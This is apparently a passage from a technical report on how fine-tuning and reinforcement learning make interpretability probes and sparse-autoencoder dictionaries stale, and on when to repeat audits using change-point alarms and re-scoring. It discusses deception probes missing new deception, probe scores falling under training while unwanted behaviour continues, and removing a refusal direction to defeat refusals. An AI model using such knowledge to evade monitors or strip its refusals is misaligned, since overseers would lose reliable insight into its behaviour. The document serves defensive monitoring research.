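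Realignment was less successful by this standard. With an ordinary linear map, the false-alarm rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases tested. With a map restricted to rotation, it was off by that much in 13. Setting a new threshold using stored harmless prompts worked better, bringing the average rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. So although the 111 probes that Duan repaired could rank examples well again, their old thresholds may still have been wrong.

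### How much of the drift is rotation?

A common rotation is the clearest example of a change that the three signals miss, so it matters how much of real drift it accounts for. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) continued training small models and found that probes matched to the earlier checkpoint fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps with all three random seeds.

Dingeto fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) to about 7,000 pairs of unlabelled activations. The map fully restored the probes' accuracy, which showed that the information was still there. Dingeto then tried simpler maps to find out what the affine map was doing. Maps that changed the activations along only one or four independent directions recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and a rotation recovered about half. Recovering nearly all of it also required changes that do not preserve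 lengths and angles, along 16 to 64 independent directions.

The split into halves is a rough estimate. Dingeto analysed three pairs of models, but only one pair consisted of an earlier and a later checkpoint of the same model. The other two pairs were models trained from different random seeds.

CKA cannot detect the rotated half but can detect the remainder, though how far it falls depends on how the activations changed. In a layer with 256 equally variable dimensions, doubling the activations along 32 of them lowers CKA to 0.81, while halving them lowers it only to 0.96. SVCCA could miss both halves, since a reversible linear map can leave it unchanged. Successful realignment is therefore a reason to doubt that SVCCA would have given a warning, although a map can restore one probe without matching all the activations.

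#### Anchored probes

If rotation is part of the problem, one solution is a probe that uses the angles between activations instead of the activations themselves. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (October 2026), Bakker and Louizos choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and train the probe on the angles between each input's activations and those of the anchors.

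They froze such probes and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The table gives the range of average AUC losses across these updates, in hundredths.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer at a time | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
| Anchored, one layer at a time | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Anchored, six layers together | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

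The probes that combined six layers held up much better, but much of that improvement may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. On the larger model, anchored probes that used one layer lost more than ordinary ones in all four fine-tuning settings. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers would be a useful control.

In these results, the anchors' activations came from the original model, so a rotation would still have changed the angles. Bakker and Louizos also recomputed the anchors with the updated model, which exactly cancels any rotation shared by all activations. This roughly halved the losses of the single-layer probes on the larger model. It did not consistently help the six-layer probes and made some worse. Rotation therefore cannot explain all the drift, which agrees with Dingeto's result.

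The ordinary probes' losses are also a reason not to treat Duan's ranking of probes as general. Duan's refusal probes, which used XSTest, were the most stable of the four kinds. The ordinary probes here used the same dataset but lost 0.05 to 0.10 AUC after a few hundred training examples.

### When refitted probes fail too

Realignment helps only if the updated model still contains the information. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha tested this during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Their prompts pair several names with words, add distracting text, and ask which word belongs to one of the names. A probe reads the answer from the model's activations.

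The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining loss suggests that the information had become harder to read with a linear probe, but the evidence is mixed. Ravulapalli and Chadha found no trend in the accuracy of a refitted probe in another measurement, on a code-trained model over 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning.

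Other stages of post-training can make a property easier for probes to detect. In OLMo-2-7B, newly fitted probes' accuracy on this task rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. This stage may also do the most damage to old probes. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which most of the gap between frozen and refitted probes had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

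Dingeto gives a clearer example of lost information. Dingeto trained a model to make its activations more similar to an imperfect reconstruction of them. Details missing from the reconstruction tended to disappear from the activations, and new probes could no longer find them. The model's perplexity, which is calculated from the loss and measures how well the model predicts text, did not change. An alarm based on the loss would therefore not have detected that information was missing, even though realigning the old probes could not have repaired them.

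Ordinary training can remove information as well. Dingeto first trained Pythia-160M with extra classifiers that kept certain words readable from its activations, then removed the classifiers and continued training. When the classifiers were removed, a new probe could identify the word eight positions earlier, out of 64 possibilities, with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 32% after 250 more steps and to 17% after 2,000, close to the level for a model trained without the classifiers. The drop was almost the same on fresh text from the original training distribution, so a change of data did not cause it. The example is artificial because the information was of little use for the training task, but an auditor may also want to monitor a property that the task does not help preserve.

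A probe's failure is harder to notice when developers train the model on the probe's scores. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares frozen probes with probes that developers keep updating or retrain from scratch during such fine-tuning. It warns that a frozen probe's score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues, which would look like an improvement in safety.

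### Old dictionaries on fine-tuned models

Dictionaries are harder to test than probes because no labels show which entries should be active. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compares dictionary outputs before and after an update. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, pausing every 400 examples to run the same test inputs through the model and through SAEs trained on the original version. The cosine similarity between the model's old and new activations stayed at 0.96 or above, but the similarity between the SAE codes (the lists of entry strengths) fell much further.

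| Examples of logical inference seen | Activations, layer 22 | SAE codes, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

The codes changed less in earlier layers, ending at 0.874 in layer 7 and 0.830 in layer 13. After fine-tuning on mathematics or on refusing harmful requests, the codes in layer 22 ended at about 0.71.

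This experiment measured cosine similarity, not CKA, so it doesn't show that similarity scores in general miss large changes in a model's features. Unlike CKA, cosine similarity is affected by rotations and includes the average activation. If a component common to all inputs made up 96% of the squared length of every activation, the cosine would be 0.96 even if everything else had changed completely, while CKA on the same data could be far lower.

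A cosine of 0.96 is also a larger change than it sounds, because the difference between two activations of equal length is then 28% as long as either one. The SAE can magnify this difference. Chopra's SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets an entry to zero unless its strength exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 1, a fall in strength from 1.05 to 0.95 sets the entry to zero. If many entries lie near their thresholds, a modest shift in the activations can produce a very different code.

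Chopra treats the fall in similarity between the codes as evidence that the representation really changed. A control with random noise would help test this. If noise that lowered the cosine between activations to 0.96 also lowered the similarity between codes to about 0.56, the fall would be little evidence of which features fine-tuning had changed.

#### Old features in new uses

The similarity of the codes also does not show whether the dictionary still describes the activations well. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Feature Drift* by training SAEs on six base models, which have only learned to predict text, and applying them to the chat versions of the same models.

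The old SAEs reconstructed the chat models' activations nearly as well as the base models'. Unexplained variance rose by about 5% when the researchers replaced ordinary text with conversations, and by only another 2–3% when they replaced the base model with the chat model. SAEs trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the old ones.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13–17% of text positions where the two models' activations differed most. Each code had 100 active entries. Of all the entries active in either model, they report that a fraction between 0.1 and 0.5 were active in both, which is roughly 18 to 67 entries. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning leaves the set of features largely in place but changes when they are active.

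Their main example is refusal in Gemma-2-2B. They selected the 64 entries that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model, and combined their directions to approximate the direction that controls refusal. Removing this combined direction from the activations reduced the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. A direction built from the entries that responded most selectively in the base model had much weaker effects. Only 5 of the 64 entries were in both groups.

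An auditor who labelled these dictionary entries on the base model could have missed their role in refusal, even though the dictionary still reconstructed the chat model's activations well. The same problem arises in the earlier example, where one feature comes to occupy another's direction.

Galichin and colleagues do not rule out that fine-tuning added features. Their approximation had a cosine of only 0.51 with the full refusal direction, so it accounts for about a quarter of that direction's squared length. A dictionary of 65,536 entries can also rebuild a new direction by combining old ones. Part of the contrast may come from the prompts, because only the chat model received its usual conversation format.

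The results from Chopra and from Galichin and colleagues are therefore consistent, because a dictionary can continue to rebuild activations well while using a different set of its entries. Both results are also compatible with a change in a feature's direction. If the direction shifts away from one entry and towards another, the SAE activates a different one, and an observer could mistake this for a new use of an old feature.

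### Information lost, moved or used differently

These possibilities have different consequences for an audit.

| What happened to the information | Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Would CKA register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It moved to another direction | Usually fails | Works | Not if all directions rotated together; otherwise to a varying degree |
| The model lost it | Fails | Fails | Only if it accounted for enough of the variance |
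| Later layers use it differently | Works | Works | Not in the layer that the probe reads |

In Duan's tests, the information had usually moved. This is the easiest case to deal with, although the auditor may need to reset the threshold too. If the model has lost the information, no probe on that layer can replace the old one, so the auditor has to look elsewhere in the model or rely on another kind of evidence.

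Probes are least able to find a change in how the model uses information. A deception probe could remain perfectly accurate while later layers stopped using the information it detects, or started using it for another purpose. Only interventions such as removing or adding the probe's direction would reveal this. The refusal example is an intermediate case because the dictionary entries also became active on different inputs, which comparing activations can in principle detect.

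### Damage without a visible transition

None of these studies needed a phase transition to find stale probes or altered codes. In Chopra's experiment, three tasks had more than one measurement, and on all three the similarity of the codes in layer 22 fell at every measurement. On the logical inference task, more than half of the drop came within the first 400 examples, before the first measurement, and the rest followed in smaller steps. The frozen probe that Ravulapalli and Chadha followed through reinforcement learning also lost accuracy at every checkpoint they sampled.

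Duan, like Bakker and Louizos, compared models only before and after each update, so these studies could have missed an abrupt change in between. None of them reports the LLC alongside the probes' scores. Still, training a model on 256 examples of refusals was enough to lower the AUC of ordinary probes by 0.05 to 0.10, and a run that short leaves very little training curve to search for a plateau.

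## Rules for deciding when to repeat an audit

If a few hundred training examples can damage a probe, an audit should come with a rule for when to repeat it. Developers already have rules for the related task of testing whether a model has acquired dangerous capabilities.

### Current triggers for testing a model again

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond to them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these frameworks each specify when to run evaluations, such as during training, before deployment and after deployment.

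Anthropic's rule depends mainly on elapsed time. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months, and a new release does not by itself require one. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

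Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google decides whether to repeat an assessment mainly by looking at capability. It carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another one only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes this could undermine its reasons for accepting the risks. To check for such changes, Google examines various checkpoints after a post-training run, using information such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks. It also sets alert thresholds to detect when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

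Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks its existing safeguards report does not address. Examples include a small update that brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and a change in how people can use a model, such as the release of its weights. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal obligations in California and the European Union, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the risk report on its most capable models. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have changed.

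The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets developers choose their own triggers. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they must describe and justify. These can be based on, for example, elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development or the level of user access. Signatories must also complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, but they need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It is hard to know which parts of an interpretability audit meet that condition.

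An earlier version of Anthropic's policy gave compute a larger role and called for evaluations with a sixfold scaling buffer, a safety margin for further growth of the model. In an October 2024 review on its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer, because its methods could not predict it with confidence. It had also finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

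None of these triggers is an internal signal, such as the LLC, a similarity score or the failure of an old probe. The companies do use or plan to use interpretability elsewhere. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans alignment assessments that incorporate mechanistic interpretability. OpenAI already uses classifiers to read its stronger models' activations at every token the models produce during reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more compute, and the whole system needs roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. OpenAI does not explain there how it checks that the classifiers still work as training changes the weights.

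Capability is a poor guide to whether probes still work, since a rotation shared by all of a model's representations can break a probe while leaving capability unchanged. OpenAI expects that fine-tuned, distilled or quantized versions of a model below its "High" capability threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless it has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. That may be sensible for capability tests, but Duan's results suggest treating fine-tuning as a much greater risk to probes than quantization.

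Ciaperoni and colleagues propose comparing a model's internals only when its behaviour changes enough between consecutive checkpoints. In their medical example, the threshold is 50 percentage points, so the 70-point fall would not have triggered a comparison if it had happened in two equal steps.

### Building an alarm

A developer who wants an internal signal to trigger an audit must first choose one that responds to the changes that would invalidate the findings. For frozen probes, the developer needs a signal that changes when the activations rotate, such as the cosine similarity between two checkpoints' activations on the same inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is more useful for claims that stay true after a rotation, such as which features interfere with one another. Estimating the local learning coefficient (LLC) takes so much sampling that a developer may do it at only some checkpoints.

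The spacing of checkpoints limits how quickly any alarm can respond. If they are 1,000 steps apart, a sudden change goes unmeasured for 500 steps on average. Closer spacing shortens this delay but creates more chances for false alarms. The spacing also has to suit the length of the run, since a short fine-tuning run could begin and end between two widely spaced checkpoints.

Next, the developer estimates how much the signal varies when nothing important has changed. Repeating the measurement on one checkpoint with different inputs or random seeds gives the measurement error. The signal also drifts during ordinary training, so the developer also needs readings from a period of training when the old probes continued to work. Ciaperoni and colleagues recommend placebo controls to separate the effect of an intervention from general drift. Here, a placebo could be a second copy of the model trained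 for the same number of steps on ordinary data.

#### The cumulative sum

The simplest threshold is a fixed limit on each reading. A cumulative sum (CUSUM), a standard method in industrial quality control, is better at detecting small but lasting changes because it adds up evidence from several readings. Let *x*ₜ be the signal at checkpoint *t*, and let μ and σ be its average and standard deviation during the stable stretch. Starting from *S*₀ = 0, the developer calculates

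*S*ₜ = max( 0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − μ)/σ − *k* )

and raises an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the smallest shift worth detecting, measured in standard deviations. Ordinary readings pull the sum back towards zero, while a lasting rise in the signal pushes it up. A second sum with the sign of (*x*ₜ − μ) reversed detects falls. An alarm based on the LLC needs both sums, since the LLC has moved in either direction during real transitions.

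With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, random noise triggers a false alarm in each of these sums about once every 940 checkpoints. The alarm takes about 10 checkpoints to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation, and fewer than 3 to detect a shift of three. These figures assume that the noise is normally distributed and independent between checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their readings may be correlated, which would cause more false alarms.

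Given enough time, a CUSUM can detect shifts much smaller than the noise, such as an LLC rise of 1.5 when estimates have a standard deviation of 4.2, as in Hoogland and colleagues' small transformer. If the rise lasted, a CUSUM with about the same rate of false alarms would detect it after roughly 50 checkpoints. Each checkpoint would need its own round of sampling, and the audit could be out of date throughout.

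The developer can also use the sum to estimate when the change began, which was probably soon after the last checkpoint at which the sum was zero. This helps them decide which saved checkpoints the old audit still describes.

#### Why a moving baseline misses slow drift

Suppose the signal rises by 0.1 standard deviations at every checkpoint after the stable stretch. Ignoring noise, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline starts to grow at checkpoint 6 and exceeds 5 at checkpoint 15, when the signal has risen by 1.5 standard deviations.

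Now suppose the developer updates the baseline at every checkpoint, using the average of the previous five readings. The signal is then always 0.3 standard deviations above its baseline. This is less than the allowance of 0.5, so the sum stays at zero. After 100 checkpoints, the signal has moved by 10 standard deviations without setting off the alarm.

Some signals change steadily during normal training, which is a reason to update the baseline. Training loss, for example, normally falls throughout a run, so a fixed baseline would soon trigger an alarm whether or not any features had changed. Subtracting the expected trend avoids this, but a slow enough rearrangement of features will look like part of the trend. Similarity to the audited checkpoint is easier to interpret because small changes since the audit add up in it.

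Under its capability rule, Google compares later versions with a fixed reference, the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment. An alarm for audits could work the same way, keeping its baseline until somebody has confirmed or replaced the old findings.

### How many alarms are real?

In a hypothetical training run with 100 checkpoints, features rearrange at 5 of them. An alarm detects 80% of the rearrangements and also goes off at 10% of the other checkpoints. It gives 4 true alarms and about 9.5 false ones, so only about 30% of the audits it prompts are necessary.

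False alarms outnumber true ones because rearrangements are rare. If there were only one rearrangement in 100 checkpoints, the same alarm would go off correctly 0.8 times on average and falsely 9.9 times. Saving checkpoints more often can increase the number of false alarms. With 1,000 checkpoints and still only 5 rearrangements, there would be 99.5 false alarms on average unless the developer raised the threshold.

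A second test can screen the alarms before a full audit begins. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, 3.6 true and 0.95 false alarms remain. Almost four in five of the resulting audits are then necessary, although the number of missed rearrangements rises from 1 to 1.4. This calculation assumes that the two tests make mistakes independently. CKA and SVCCA would be a poor pair, since neither detects a rotation applied equally to all activations. Applying the old probes to labelled examples is a better second test because it directly measures how well they still work.

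Even without a second test, this alarm would be more useful than a fixed schedule with the same number of audits. Spreading 13.5 audits evenly over the run puts them about 7.4 checkpoints apart, so the average delay between a rearrangement and the next audit is 3.2 checkpoints. The alarm triggers an immediate audit for four of the five rearrangements. For the fifth, the delay is about 7.4 checkpoints, until another alarm, usually a false one, triggers an audit. The average delay across all five is 1.5 checkpoints.

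If an alarm went off at random at 10% of checkpoints, the average wait between a rearrangement and the next audit would be 9 checkpoints, compared with 4.5 for ten evenly spaced audits. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, an alarm has to catch about 56% of rearrangements to match an even schedule. These comparisons assume that rearrangements are sudden and that each audit brings the findings fully up to date. Nobody appears to have measured what share of rearrangements the loss, the LLC or CKA catches in a language model at that false-alarm rate, so a developer cannot yet tell whether any of them reaches 56%.

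### Three policies compared

A developer can audit on a fixed schedule, wait for a change-point alarm, or regularly apply the old probes and dictionaries to a small reference set. The table summarises what each option requires and what it can miss.

| Policy | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | A full audit at every set date or stage | Changes between audits, until the next one |
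| Change-point alarm | The signal at every checkpoint, plus audits after false alarms | Rotations, if the signal ignores them; changes to a few features; slow drift, if the baseline moves |
| Re-scoring | Labelled examples, and a run of the updated model on them | Features that the first audit never covered; changes in how later layers use a feature |

A schedule works without a theory of how features change. It also gives auditors regular opportunities to look for new features, and outsiders can easily check whether the developer kept to it. A developer could tie the schedule to development stages instead of calendar dates, requiring a full audit after each major stage of post-training and a lighter check after quantization. Too short an interval can lower the quality of the work, as Anthropic's experience with its three-month deadline suggests.

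A change-point alarm makes most sense in a long run with many saved checkpoints, where features change abruptly and the developer has tested the signal on the relevant layer. It can respond to a change in features that nobody has labelled. The stage boundaries in the LLC curves of small transformers are the most encouraging precedent, although researchers found them after training. An alarm is less suitable for a short fine-tuning run, which may end before a CUSUM has enough readings.

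Re-scoring tests the findings directly. The developer keeps a fixed set of labelled inputs for each probe, runs the updated model on them, and applies the original probe and threshold. This takes little compute, since 2,000 prompts averaging 500 tokens come to 1 million tokens, about half as many as Pythia processed in a single training step.

How small the reference set can be depends on how rare the errors are. A probe with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 10 of 1,000 harmless prompts, give or take 3, so a rise to 20 stands out. With only 100 prompts, the expected number is 1, and 2 flags would be weak evidence of a change.

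The developer should check both how well a dictionary rebuilds the activations and which of its entries respond to the labelled inputs, because an old dictionary can still rebuild the activations well after its entries have taken on new roles. For claims about causes, it makes sense to repeat a few of the original steering experiments. If a probe fails only because its direction has moved, the developer can usually realign it and set a new threshold instead of repeating the whole audit.

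However, re-scoring cannot find features that the first audit didn't cover. If a model develops a new form of deception after the audit, all the old probes may still pass. The results are also hard to interpret when one feature replaces another. In the earlier example, where feature 6 takes over feature 5's arrow, labelled examples of feature 5 would show that its probe no longer responds to them, but only examples of feature 6 would show what the probe now detects. The reference set must also stay out of the training data, since a model may treat examples it has trained on differently from new ones.

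A sensible rule would combine the three policies. The developer would re-score each new version before relying on its probes, and also at regular checkpoints during long reinforcement learning runs. Full audits would follow major training stages, with a maximum interval between them, and an alarm could trigger the next one early. OpenAI already documents foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may no longer hold. An auditor could do the same for each finding, for example by stating that a deception probe needs rechecking after any fine-tuning.

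If the alarm goes off but all the old probes pass, the change may have been harmless, or it may involve features that the audit never covered. A developer who only re-scores the old probes would skip a new audit in both cases. Before ruling one out, the developer could look at the inputs whose activations changed most and check whether the old dictionary still explains those activations.
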